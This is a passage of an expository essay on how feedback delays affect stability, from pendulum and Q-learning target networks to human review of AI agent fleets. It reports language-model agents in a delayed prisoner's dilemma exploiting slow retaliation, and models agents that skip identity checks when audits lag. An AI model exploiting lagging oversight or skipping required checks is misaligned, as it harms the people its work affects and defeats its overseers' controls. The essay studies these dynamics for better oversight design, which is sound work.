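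Pyragas's controller is mainly used in chaotic systems. These have many possible cycles but don't stay on any of them, because small deviations grow. An ordinary controller must be given its target state, as *Stabilization of second order nonlinear equations with variable delay* (2016) explains, while Pyragas's controller compares the system only with its own past. To keep the system on a cycle, it therefore needs the cycle's length but not its shape.

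The same feature limits what the method can do. The correction is zero for anything that repeats with period T, including a system stuck at a harmful steady value. It also can't stop a fault that simply grows. If a fault grows at rate a and the controller uses only the difference, then

x′(t) = a x(t) + K[x(t − τ) − x(t)].

A solution growing at rate s must satisfy s = a − K(1 − e^(−sτ)). At s = 0 the right side is a, which is larger than the left, and for large s the left side is larger, so the two must be equal at some positive s, whatever the gain K and the delay τ. A fault that doubles every two hours will therefore keep growing, although perhaps more slowly. De Wolff and Schneider (2021), in *Geometric invariance of determining and resonating centers*, prove limits of this kind for a broad class of steady states.

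The limits took longer to establish for cycles. A cycle's Floquet multipliers are the factors by which small deviations change over one cycle, so a multiplier above 1 means growth. According to a theorem by Nakajima, Pyragas control could never stabilize a cycle with an odd number of real multipliers above 1. *Refuting the odd number limitation of time-delayed feedback control* gives a counterexample in an autonomous system, meaning one with no external timing signal. *An analytical limitation for time-delayed feedback control in autonomous systems* (2011) then proved a narrower limit for such systems, and *Time-Delayed Feedback Control Design Beyond the Odd Number Limitation* (2013) gave a procedure for designing controllers for cycles that researchers had thought uncontrollable. The odd-number limit still holds for systems with an external timing signal. Engineers can get around it by adding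 an artificial unstable component to the system, according to *Generic stabilizability for time-delayed feedback control* (2015).

### Learning from an outdated copy

A well-known deliberate delay in machine learning is found in Q-learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. A neural network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action, training moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's estimate of the value of the next situation. Changing the network therefore also changes the target, so errors in the estimates can feed back into the target and grow.

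*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) traces the usual remedy to the 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues. DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the network, called the target network, and replaces that copy only at intervals.

The old copy does not measure a rate of change. It holds the target still while the network approaches it. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives an exact formula for the case where the estimates are linear in the network's parameters. With one parameter and a fixed choice of actions, it is simple. Let p be the factor by which the error would change if the network fully reached each held target, and let each update cover a fraction q of the remaining distance. If the copy is replaced every m updates, each period multiplies the error by

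p + (1 − q)^m × (1 − p).

If p = −0.5 and q = 1.6, each update overshoots the held target by 60%. Replacing the copy after every update multiplies the error by −1.4 each time, so training diverges. Replacing it every two updates multiplies the error by 0.04 over each pair, because the first update overshoots the held target and the second comes back past it and lands close to the right answer.

Waiting longer between replacements can also hurt. With p = −2 and q = 0.2, replacing the copy after every update multiplies the error by 0.4, but replacing it every five updates multiplies the error by −1.02, so the error grows. If p is above 1, the error grows for every replacement period. In the full linear model, an intermediate period can fail Lee's stability test even when very short and very long ones pass. Lee also shows that training cannot converge to the right answer if the copy is never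 replaced.

Some of this carries over to more realistic settings. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) prove in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that, under mild conditions, replacing the target network at a well-tuned interval can guarantee convergence for nonlinear networks. But for a related problem, inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that target networks make learning steadier without changing where it ends up, so they do not prevent divergence when the updates diverge even if each is solved fully.

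Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, tested different intervals between target updates on a small grid world and a simulated lunar landing. With short intervals, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium ones, it could be fast but then stalled, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. They also proved that, for Q-learning with a separate table entry for each action in each situation, the best interval grows during training. Early on, a rough estimate is enough to move in the right direction, but later each target needs more samples to average out the noise. If future rewards lose 1% of their value per step, their schedule doubles the interval about every 100 updates of the target.

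Researchers have also found ways to train without the old copy. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) keeps a Q-learning system stable without it by normalizing the signals inside the network (LayerNorm) and penalizing large parameters. Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, measured how much performance, averaged over the whole of training, drops when the copy is removed. On 15 Atari games, the drop was 60% for plain DQN but only 10% with LayerNorm. When the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the drop was 26% even with LayerNorm.

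Much of the old copy's benefit in plain DQN therefore came from compensating for a network that other methods can now stabilize. The delay is no longer essential, but it still helps in most of these tests. Vincent and colleagues point out that even some methods designed to work without a target network improve when one is added back. They also found that a small part of the old copy can be enough. Keeping an old copy of only the network's last layer cut plain DQN's loss from 60% to 18%.

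The old copy gives outdated guidance. In tests on four small games, Pleiss and colleagues found that in 97.8% of snapshots, the current network was closer to the next copy than the existing copy was. Their method still computes targets from the old copy, but gives priority to examples on which the old and current networks agree. It raised the median peak score on a ten-game Atari benchmark by 38%. As with the pendulum, the old information was more useful alongside current information than by itself.

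### Does a human review delay qualify?

In all these cases the designer knows the delay and chooses it to suit the system. The pendulum's delay has to be shorter than half a cycle, Pyragas's delay has to match the period of the cycle he wants, and a target network's update interval has to suit the learning rate and the noise. The delay also stays roughly constant or changes on a schedule the designer controls.

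The requirement that the delay be constant is the least strict of these conditions. In *Delay Switching across the Stability Boundary*, Ohira simulated the simple correction loop x′(t) = −1.5x(t − τ), whose critical delay is 1.05. The loop was unstable with a constant delay of 1.05 but stable when the delay alternated between 0.92 and 1.18, which has the same average. However, the delay switched every 0.01 time units, so the variations averaged out long before the system could respond to any one of them. A review delay that is short for weeks and then long for weeks does not average out in this way.

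A company can measure its review delay afterwards from records of when each case arrived and when the reviewer answered. But the delay probably varies. It includes time in the queue, so it tends to grow when errors surge, which is when the reviewer most needs to know whether they are rising or falling. Companies also don't normally choose the delay to match the fleet's behaviour, which would require knowing whether the fleet oscillates and how long a cycle takes.

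The review delay also makes all of the reviewer's information older. The pendulum controller works because it can compare a current reading with an old one. A reviewer whose newest figure is two days old has no current reading, and waiting another day won't give her one. An ordinary review delay therefore doesn't meet the conditions that make delay useful inside a correction loop. This is an inference from the equations, since the experiments above used simulated systems and game-playing networks, not human reviewers.

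A company can still compare current and past error rates without slowing anyone down. If its monitor stores past figures with the times they describe, it can show today's error rate next to an earlier one and divide the change by the time between them, which also corrects for uneven gaps. The interval still matters, because if the error rate swings in a seven-day cycle, a reviewer who compares each Monday with the previous Monday will see no change. Comparing each day with the day before will show her which way the rate is moving.

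## When a moderate delay is worse than none or a long one

Some loops work with a short delay, fail with a moderate one and work again with a long one. A company that tried only short and moderate delays would conclude that delay is harmful, while one that tried only moderate and long delays would conclude that it helps.

Once the refund reviewer's loop becomes unstable, a longer delay can't make it stable again. The loop can oscillate at a constant size when the delay is a quarter of a cycle, which is the critical delay, and at every delay longer than that by a whole number of cycles. As the delay passes each of these values, another growing oscillation appears, and none disappears. Yan and Shi (2015), in *Stability Switches in a Logistic Population Model*, call the loss of stability permanent in models with a single delayed correction. Hata and Matsunaga (2022), in *Stability Switches in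 a Linear Differential Equation with Two Delays*, note that this remains true if the loop also has an immediate correction.

A loop needs some additional condition to become stable again at longer delays. The system being corrected may oscillate on its own, the disturbance may recur on a schedule, or the parties may be retaliating against each other.

### Systems with a rhythm of their own

Suppose the company automates part of the reviewer's job. A program watches the current error rate and adjusts how fast the permissions tighten or loosen. On its own, this program makes the rate swing around its target, and the swings shrink slowly. A manager then adds a weaker adjustment of the same kind, based on older figures. In suitable units, the excess follows

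x″(t) + 0.1x′(t) + x(t) + 0.2x(t − τ) = 0.

The term x(t) is the program's pull towards the target, 0.1x′(t) is a little friction, and 0.2x(t − τ) is the manager's delayed pull, which is a fifth as strong as the program's. If her figures are current, each swing is 75% as large as the one a cycle earlier.

For a steady swing at angular frequency ω, splitting the manager's late pull into a current pull and a friction term, as in the previous section, gives

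x″ + [0.1 − 0.2 sin(ωτ)/ω] x′ + [1 + 0.2 cos(ωτ)] x = 0.

The first bracket is the total friction. A swing keeps its size if that bracket is zero and the second one equals ω², which means that

sin(ωτ) = ω/2 and cos(ωτ) = 5(ω² − 1).

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, so

ω⁴ − 1.99ω² + 0.96 = 0.

This equation has two positive solutions, ω = 1.081 and ω = 0.906. *Stability and Bifurcation in the Harmonic Oscillator with Multiple, Delayed Feedback Loops* (Campbell, 1999) gives the same derivation for any strength of friction and feedback.

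At the faster frequency, swings keep their size when the delay is 0.53 and every 5.81 units after that, because adding one whole cycle to the delay doesn't affect a steady swing. Just beyond each of these delays, the total friction is negative and the swings grow. At the slower frequency, swings keep their size at a delay of 2.95 and every 6.93 units after that. Just beyond each of these delays, the friction is positive again, so swings that were growing start to shrink. Merging the two sequences in order gives every range of delays in which the loop is stable.

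| Window begins | Window ends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2.95 | 6.34 | 3.39 |
| 9.88 | 12.15 | 2.28 |
| 16.81 | 17.97 | 1.16 |
| 23.74 | 23.78 | 0.04 |

If each of the program's own swings takes a week, the loop is stable when the manager's figures are less than 14 hours old, unstable when they are between 14 hours and 3.3 days old, and stable again from 3.3 to 7.1 days.

A delay in the second window can make the swings fade much faster than they do with no delay. At a delay of 1.5 units, each swing is 31% larger than the last, but at 4.5 units, each is only 28% as large as the last. The swings fade at 4.5 units because the pull arrives a little more than half a cycle late, when it opposes the motion.

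The windows run out because the delays that end a window come every 5.81 units, while the delays that begin one come every 6.93. Each window after the second is therefore 1.12 units shorter than the one before. As the delay increases beyond 23.78, the loop reaches another destabilising delay, at 29.59, before the next stabilising one, at 30.67. By then it has two growing oscillations and loses only one, so it never becomes stable again. Kenneth Cooke and Zvi Grossman analysed this kind of switching in 1982, and Yan and Shi give the same explanation for why it must stop after finitely many switches.

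The pattern also depends on the gain, which is the strength of the manager's delayed correction. Campbell's formula shows that below a gain of about 0.1, no delay can destabilise this loop, because friction always outweighs the delayed correction. At a gain of 0.5, the first stable window ends at a delay of 0.20, and there is only one more, from 4.22 to 5.36. Above roughly 0.64 there is no second window, and the loop is unstable at every delay beyond the first critical one. So this loop regains stability at longer delays only if the delayed correction is strong enough to destabilise it but clearly weaker than the immediate one.

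An oscillator without friction can also switch between stable and unstable as the delay grows. Li (2019), in *On stability of a harmonic oscillator with a delayed feedback system*, found a case that is stable at a delay of 2 and unstable at 4. The ranges of settings that gave stability also shrank as the delay grew. Beretta and Breda (2016), in *Discrete or Distributed Delay?*, investigated the same switching from stable to unstable and back in a model of a population whose members take time to mature.

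Nor does the system need momentum, if the correction combines readings of two different ages. Hata and Matsunaga analyse the loop

x′(t) = −a x(t) − b x(t − τ) − c x(t − 2τ).

With a = 1, b = 1.2 and c = 0.8, the loop is stable for delays up to 2.35, unstable from there to 6.05, stable again up to 10.47 and unstable for all longer delays, according to the formulas. An oversight loop could resemble this one if an automatic monitor and a slower human audit both changed the same permissions. But the formulas apply only when one reading is exactly twice as old as the other, and real audits are unlikely to keep to that ratio.

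These results are proved for linear equations, and nobody appears to have measured such a window in the oversight of AI agents. To use one on purpose, a company would need reliable estimates of both the fleet's natural frequency and the delay. Atay makes the same point about using delayed feedback in large social and economic systems.

The delay would also have to stay in the window. If half of the manager's corrections arrived after 1.5 units and half after 4.5, their effects on friction would almost cancel. The loop would be stable, but the manager would do almost nothing to damp the swings.

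### Disturbances that recur

A fleet with no rhythm of its own can still face a disturbance that has one. Suppose harder refund cases arrive every weekend, so that without any correction the error rate swings between 30 and 70 over the week. The reviewer tries to cancel this by changing permissions. She sets her correction to a fraction g of what the disturbance was τ days earlier. If the disturbance has size 1 and period T, what remains is

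cos(2πt/T) − g cos(2π(t − τ)/T).

Each wave can be drawn as an arrow, with the wave's size as its length and the wave's timing as its direction. The remaining wave is the third side of the triangle that the two arrows form, so by the law of cosines its size is

√(1 + g² − 2g cos(2πτ/T)).

The table applies this formula to the weekly swing, which is 20 errors per 1,000 either side of the average when nobody corrects it.

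| Delay in days | Swing at g = 0.5 | Swing at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 24 | 31 |
| 3.5 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 |

With a full-sized correction, a delay of half a week doubles the swing, because the reviewer tightens permissions most when the cases are easiest. A delay of a whole week cancels the swing completely. The correction reduces the swing only if cos(2πτ/T) is greater than g/2, where τ is the delay, T is the period and g is the size of the correction. For a full-sized correction, the delay must be within 28 hours (a sixth of a period) of a whole number of weeks. For a half-sized correction, the limit is 35 hours.

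This isn't instability. The swing at a delay of 3.5 days is twice as large as it would be without a correction, but it does not keep growing. The formula also assumes that the reviewer can tell the disturbance apart from the effects of her own corrections. If she instead sets permissions in proportion to the error rate she sees, the remaining swing is

1 ÷ √(1 + g² + 2g cos(2πτ/T)).

At g = 0.5, a half-week delay now doubles the swing instead of raising it by half, and a one-week delay reduces it by only a third.

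The recovery at seven days happens only if next weekend resembles the last one. If a software update causes a single bad Monday, a correction that arrives a week later is too late to fix it and makes review needlessly strict the following Monday. Longer delays also require more exact timing. With a full-sized correction and a delay of one period, the reviewer gains nothing if she misjudges the period by about 17%, and with a delay of ten periods, an error of 1.7% has the same effect.

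The economist Milton Friedman found a condition that also covers irregular disturbances. It comes from *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*, an essay from 1951 that he republished in 1953. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, describes the essay as an argument that activist short-run policy was likely to make an economy less stable. Let X be how far income would stray from its target without the policy, and let Y be what the policy adds. If their standard deviations are σ_X and σ_Y and the correlation between them is r, then the variance of the result is

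σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2r σ_X σ_Y.

The policy therefore reduces the variance only if

r < −σ_Y ÷ (2σ_X).

A countermeasure as large as the disturbance reduces the total variance only if its correlation with the disturbance is below −0.5. If the two are uncorrelated, the countermeasure adds its full variance to the disturbance's. For the weekly wave, r is −cos(2πτ/T) and σ_Y/σ_X is g, so Friedman's condition becomes the one above.

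The condition also shows why performance does not recover at long delays when the disturbance is irregular. Suppose the correlation between today's disturbance and an earlier one halves with each day between them. A full-sized correction then leaves the standard deviation unchanged at a delay of one day and raises it by 22% at two days. At very long delays, the increase levels off at 41%.

Making the correction smaller helps. The best correction is −r times the disturbance, and it removes a share r² of the variance. With a one-day delay, the best correction is half of full size and removes a quarter of the variance. With a three-day delay, it is an eighth of full size and removes less than 2%, so the reviewer might as well leave the permissions unchanged.

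### Retaliation between AI agents

The most direct evidence of this pattern in AI agents comes from *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), in which pairs of language-model agents played a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

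The two agents played through a server for 60 simulated seconds. Once a second, each agent received the current choices and scores and a record of every strategy change in the past 15 seconds. It then wrote down what it inferred about the other player, predicted what would follow from cooperating or defecting, and chose its next strategy. Each choice took a fixed 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to reach the server and the other agent. The prompt described this delay and included an instruction to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

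Nishimoto and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, running ten trials per model at each delay. They gave every agent the same personality, which was highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not at all conscientious. They measured how often the agents cooperated over the last 20 seconds of each trial.

Both models cooperated most with no delay. Mutual cooperation fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed with delay, so the changes in cooperation came almost entirely from changes in exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates.

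Nishimoto and colleagues explain this by two effects that work in opposite directions. A longer delay gives an agent more time to profit from defecting before the other can respond. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote about its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then chose to defect. But retaliation also keeps a conflict going. The agents mostly copied each other's last visible move, so one defection could set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. With a longer delay, each step in the chain takes longer and fewer steps occur.

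They tested this explanation with a simplified model. At each step, an agent copies the other's move with probability p. Otherwise, it defects with probability α times the delay. With p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, the average of 500 trials largely reproduced the dip and recovery.

The length of the trials makes the recovery hard to interpret. Nishimoto and colleagues chose the last 20 seconds so that behaviour would have settled, but at the longest delay, 20 seconds, the agents had barely begun to respond to each other by then. A choice made at the start appears at second 20, the reply at second 40, and the reply to that only as the trial ends. The last 20 seconds therefore show choices made between seconds 20 and 40, when the agents had seen only each other's opening moves. At a delay of 5 seconds, there is time for about a dozen moves and replies.

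Their simplified model shows how much this could matter. Assume that both agents start by cooperating, each copies the move it can currently see, and the probability of defecting can't exceed 1. With p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the expected rates of mutual cooperation are as follows.

| Delay | Last 20 seconds of a one-minute trial | Last 20 seconds of a ten-minute trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
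| 5 seconds | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 39% | under 1% |
| 15 seconds | 56% | under 1% |
| 20 seconds | 66% | under 1% |

The one-minute trials have the same dip and partial recovery as the experiment, but the ten-minute trials have no recovery. Each round of copying passes on the old defections and adds some new ones, so cooperation keeps falling. A long delay only reduces the number of rounds that fit into a minute.

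The recovery in the experiment may still have been lasting. The real agents often went back to cooperating soon after defecting, which the simplified model leaves out, so their chains may end sooner. But the model isn't evidence for a lasting recovery, because it produces the same curve without one. A four-minute trial with a 20-second delay would be a fairer comparison, because it would contain as many delays as a one-minute trial with a 5-second delay.

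The agents' short memory is another possible cause. When one agent defects, the other's retaliation appears on the server one full delay after the defection does. At a delay of 20 seconds, the defection has dropped out of the 15-second record by the time the retaliation arrives, so the first agent sees its opponent start to defect but has no record of provoking it. The longest delay therefore changed what the agents could learn from their history as well as how quickly they could respond. A test with a longer memory could separate these two effects.

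The sample is also small, with one personality and two models from 2025. The finding that a moderate delay encouraged exploitation is better supported than the recovery, since it doesn't depend on the longest delays and fits the reasons an agent wrote down.

### The same game with people

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had run a similar game with students, who played for money in 60-second periods, with a new partner each period. (The variance condition above is Milton Friedman's, not Daniel Friedman's.) In the continuous version, players could switch at any time and saw the other's switch within a twentieth of a second. In other versions, the experimenters divided the minute into equal stages, and players learned each other's choice only at the end of each stage.

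Once the players had some experience, they cooperated with each other close to 80% of the time in continuous play, about 30% of the time with eight stages, and 0% with a single stage. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of stages from 2 to 60. Cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the stages got longer. It was close to the continuous level with one-second stages and not far from zero with two 30-second stages. Cooperation among people therefore did not recover when the stages were longest.

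The payoffs may explain this. In the hardest version of the game, players earned 10 each for mutual cooperation, 8 each for mutual defection, and 18 for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose one player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the period. Defecting first gains the other player 8 in that stage but loses 2 in every later stage, so it is profitable only in the last four stages. That means the last 4 seconds with 60 stages, the last half minute with eight, and the whole period with two.

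The same reasoning predicts that the language-model agents would cooperate least at the longest delay. An agent that defects gains 2 points a second until the retaliation appears, and loses 2 points a second afterwards. Defecting therefore raises its score if less than twice the delay remains when the defection takes effect. With a 5-second delay, that is true only in the last 10 seconds. With a 20-second delay, it is true of practically every defection, because none can take effect before second 20. The agents that went back to cooperating at delays of 15 and 20 seconds did so even though defecting had become more rewarding.

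The two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. The students played at least 32 periods and could learn from each one, while the agents had no experience of earlier trials and were prompted to be agreeable. The delays also differed, since the students received all their news at the end of a stage. But having few chances to reply cannot be enough to restore cooperation, because the students had the fewest chances in the two-stage game and hardly cooperated at all. Network structure also matters. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) derive a condition for cooperation that depends on how many locations the agents occupy and how far apart those locations are in the network.

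Overseers don't always want agents to cooperate. Friedman and Oprea open with a computer system from the early 1990s that let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch each other's. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier for the airlines to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to 2 billion dollars. If AI agents were setting prices, a delay that made them stop cooperating could benefit customers.

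### Recognising the pattern

A company needs to test at least three delays to find such a dip, and more if it wants to know where the dip begins and ends. It should run each test for the same number of delay periods or cycles, rather than the same number of hours. Otherwise a slow loop can look stable because it hasn't had time to fail.

It also helps to know what causes the swings. If the manager stops correcting for a while and the error rate still swings after a disturbance, the system has a rhythm of its own. If the swings follow the calendar regardless of when the last disturbance occurred, the disturbance is recurring. In retaliation, one agent's change of behaviour follows another's by about the length of the delay. A company could test for this by varying the delay and checking whether the gap changes with it.

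Before a long delay is chosen because it works better than a moderate one, it should be compared with a short delay and with a moderate delay paired with a weaker correction. In the game, agents whose cooperation recovered under a long delay still cooperated less than agents with no delay. In the weekly example, a seven-day delay only matches the result of no delay, and only after a first week without correction. In the refund fleet, a lasting fault that adds 20 errors per 1,000 would cause about 2,000 extra wrong actions before the first response.

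The manager's loop is the exception, since figures delayed by 4.5 units damp its swings better than current ones. But the manager could get that damping more reliably by comparing a current figure with an earlier one, because the delay only works within a certain range. If a software update changed the fleet's rhythm, that range would shift and the same delay could make the swings grow.

A company with a long delay should be careful about how it shortens the delay. If the manager's figures go from 5 units old to 2, the loop moves from a stable window into the unstable range, and faster reporting will seem to have caused the instability. She could avoid this by first reducing the gain of her corrections to below 0.1, where no delay destabilises the loop. Once the figures are less than 0.53 units old, she can return to the original gain.

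## Late penalties and agents that adapt to them

When enforcement lags behind behaviour, agents can gain by breaking a rule. Suppose the company scores its refund agents on how many cases they close, and skipping an identity check saves time. The company sets each month's number of audits based on how many checks were skipped the month before. After a month of careful work, audits are rare, and an agent that notices this can skip checks at little risk. The extra audits start a month later, when the agents may already be working carefully again. The agents here respond to the risk of a penalty as well as to changes in their permissions, which were all the fleet responded to in the earlier refund examples.

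### A population that responds to enforcement

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which a share x breaks the rules and the rest comply. Breaking the rules brings an extra benefit a, and a penalty costs C. An institution sets the probability of a penalty, p, according to the share of rule-breakers a time Δ ago. The share then changes at the rate

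x′(t) = x(t) (1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − Δ))].

The bracket is the net gain from breaking the rules, so rule-breaking spreads when it is positive and declines when it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) makes the share change fastest when the population is evenly split. This is a replicator equation, a standard model of how strategies spread when they do better than average.

The probability of a penalty follows an S-shaped curve,

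p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − c))),

where c is the share at which the probability reaches one half and k is the sharpness of the response. At a low k, penalties become gradually more likely as rule-breaking increases. At a high k, the institution switches abruptly from tolerance to a crackdown.

The share of the population that breaks the rules holds steady when the expected penalty, pC, equals the benefit, a, so p = a/C. In Itkin's example, a is 2, C is 7, k is 10 and c is 0.72. The steady probability of a penalty is therefore 2/7, and 63% of the population breaks the rules.

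Now suppose the institution is working from an old figure for the share of rule-breakers. If that figure is 55%, the formula gives a penalty probability of 15% and an expected penalty of about 1.1, so breaking the rules yields 0.9 more than complying. If it is 70%, the expected penalty is about 3.2, and breaking the rules yields 1.2 less than complying. In both cases, the current share of rule-breakers doesn't affect the risk of a penalty.

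For small disturbances around the steady share x*, this equation reduces to the simple correction loop with a gain of C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*), where p′ is the slope of the penalty curve. The threshold of π/2 for that loop then gives the critical delay:

Δ_c = π ÷ [2 C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*)].

In the example, the critical delay is about 0.47 time units. The units are abstract, so this can't be converted into hours or days. Itkin also proves that when the delay is just above the critical value, the swings settle into a regular cycle instead of growing without limit. The cycle starts small and gets larger as the delay increases.

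### Sharp and gradual penalties

At the steady share, the slope of the penalty curve is k × (a/C) × (1 − a/C), so a sharper response raises the gain and shortens the critical delay. The results below keep the other numbers in Itkin's example fixed.

| Sharpness k | Steady share of rule-breakers | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 40 | 70% | 0.13 |

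In this example, a sharper response also allows more rule-breaking, because the institution does little until the share is close to 72%. If the benefit of breaking the rules were more than half the penalty, sharpening the response would lower the steady share instead.

A heavier penalty, by contrast, reduces rule-breaking but requires the institution to work from more recent figures. If C doubles from 7 to 14 while k stays at 10, the steady share falls from 63% to 54% and the critical delay falls from 0.47 to 0.37.

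The company could also speed up only part of its response. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel, 2017) analyses a similar population in which each consequence arrives either at once or after a fixed delay. If at most half of the consequences are late, no delay, however long, makes the steady state unstable. If 60% are late, the delay at which it becomes unstable is, by the paper's formula, 3.3 times as long as when all are late. This suggests basing at least half of the audit level on current figures, even if the rest has to depend on last month's count. The result covers only small disturbances around the steady state.

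### The simulation

Itkin then simulated a network of 240 agents in six communities. At each step, every agent chose a loyal, moderate or radical action. More radical actions brought larger rewards but larger penalties. The chance of a penalty depended on the level, Δ steps earlier, of the "alarm", a weighted average of all the agents' activity. Itkin ran the simulation 50 times for each setting, with 500 steps per run.

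He compared three types of agent. Fixed-policy agents chose at random, with probabilities that never changed. Reactive agents had no memory and applied a threshold rule to the latest alarm figure. Learning agents used Q-learning, with a table of values for 36 situations defined by the alarm level, the neighbours' activity, whether the agent had recently received a penalty, and whether it linked different communities.

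Itkin called a run "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeded 40% at any point in its second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30%, so "runaway" here means a large swing that stays within limits.

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
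| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents show the effect of delay most clearly. Every run was stable with no delay, and 90% were stable with a delay of two steps, but 62% were runaway at three steps. The percentages depend on the 40% cut-off. At a delay of 20 steps, the share of runaway runs was 100% with a cut-off of 30% and 64% with a cut-off of 50%, but the order of the three types stayed the same.

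The fixed-policy agents are immune because they ignore the alarm, which breaks the feedback loop. Penalties can't deter them for the same reason, so their 0% doesn't show that enforcement worked.

Itkin concludes that memory of past penalties partly protects the learning agents. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate memory, because the learning agents also took a random action 8% of the time. Itkin names random exploration as one reason the simulation is steadier than the equation. A fairer comparison would give the reactive agents the same amount of randomness. Without delay, the learning agents were less steady than the reactive ones, with about 42% of their runs stable.

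More capable learners might also lose this protection. The agents see the same out-of-date alarm figure that sets their current risk, and one agent among 240 hardly affects it. Rewards and penalties both increase in proportion to how radical an action is, so an agent that wants the highest reward should be fully radical when the alarm is low and fully loyal when it is high. This is close to what the reactive agents do. Itkin tested simple learners, not language models. A language model that understood the rule might behave more like a reactive agent, and some of the language-model agents in the prisoner's dilemma took advantage of late retaliation.

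Gradual penalties helped the learning agents but did not fully stabilise them. With a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16% at a penalty sharpness of 3 to 64% at a sharpness of 40. The biggest increase, from 28% to 52%, came between sharpness 7 and 10. In another test, Itkin let the institution learn how hard to enforce, using the same late figures. The share of runaway runs fell from 32% to 20%, a drop that could be due to chance, while the share with smaller but lasting swings rose from 32% to 40%.

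### Cooperation when news arrives late

Game theorists have found that late information does not always prevent cooperation. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) studies players who meet repeatedly and learn about each other's actions after a lag. Each observation is dated, so a player knows which action it describes.

Suppose two players choose once a day, and news of each choice arrives up to six days late. They can treat each day of the week as a separate game, responding on Mondays only to what happened on earlier Mondays, and likewise for the other days. News of one Monday's choices always arrives before the next Monday, so each of the seven games works as if there were no lag.

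The drawback of separate games is that each game's next round is a week away instead of a day. Let δ be the value of a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. In the prisoner's dilemma that the language-model agents play, if each player responds to a defection by defecting forever, cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.5. With seven separate games, δ⁷ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.906. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that if sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome without lags, sufficiently patient players can also sustain it with lags of limited length.

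They extend the result to lags of unlimited length under stronger assumptions. For two players, news must be almost perfectly accurate and must rarely fail to arrive at all. For larger groups that share a noisy signal, players must also be able to message each other quickly. A player who has not yet seen a signal must be nearly certain that somebody else has.

These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee that agents will reach it. They also depend on players caring about future payoffs, after allowing for the chance that the interaction ends first. An agent that stops running when its task ends has little to lose from a penalty imposed a week later. The penalty would have to affect something that lasts, such as its operator's access rights or the training of its successor.

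### Releasing results in batches

Late information can even make cooperation easier if the evidence is noisy. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) distinguish making the players more patient from reporting accumulated results sooner. These changes have the same effect when players can observe each other perfectly, but their effects can differ when observation is imperfect, because honest players sometimes produce bad results and suffer penalties they don't deserve.

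Suppose an agent's operator earns 1 unit a week from honest work and can gain an extra 0.5 by cheating. Audits are bad in 10% of honest weeks and 30% of weeks with cheating. If the company reports every result weekly, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 20 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 2.5 to deter cheating. An honest operator receives that penalty one week in ten and loses an average of 0.25 a week.

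Now suppose the company releases the results every two weeks and imposes a penalty only if both weeks are bad. An honest operator has a 1% chance of being penalized, and one week of cheating raises it to 3%. The penalty must rise to 25 to deter cheating, but the honest operator's expected loss is still 0.25, now spread over two weeks. Cheating in both weeks raises the chance to 9%, so the same penalty also deters cheating twice. The same calculation applies to longer batches if future payoffs count almost as much as current ones.

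| Weeks in a batch | Honest operator's chance of a penalty per batch | Penalty needed | Honest operator's average loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1% | 25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 250 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2,500 | 0.063 |

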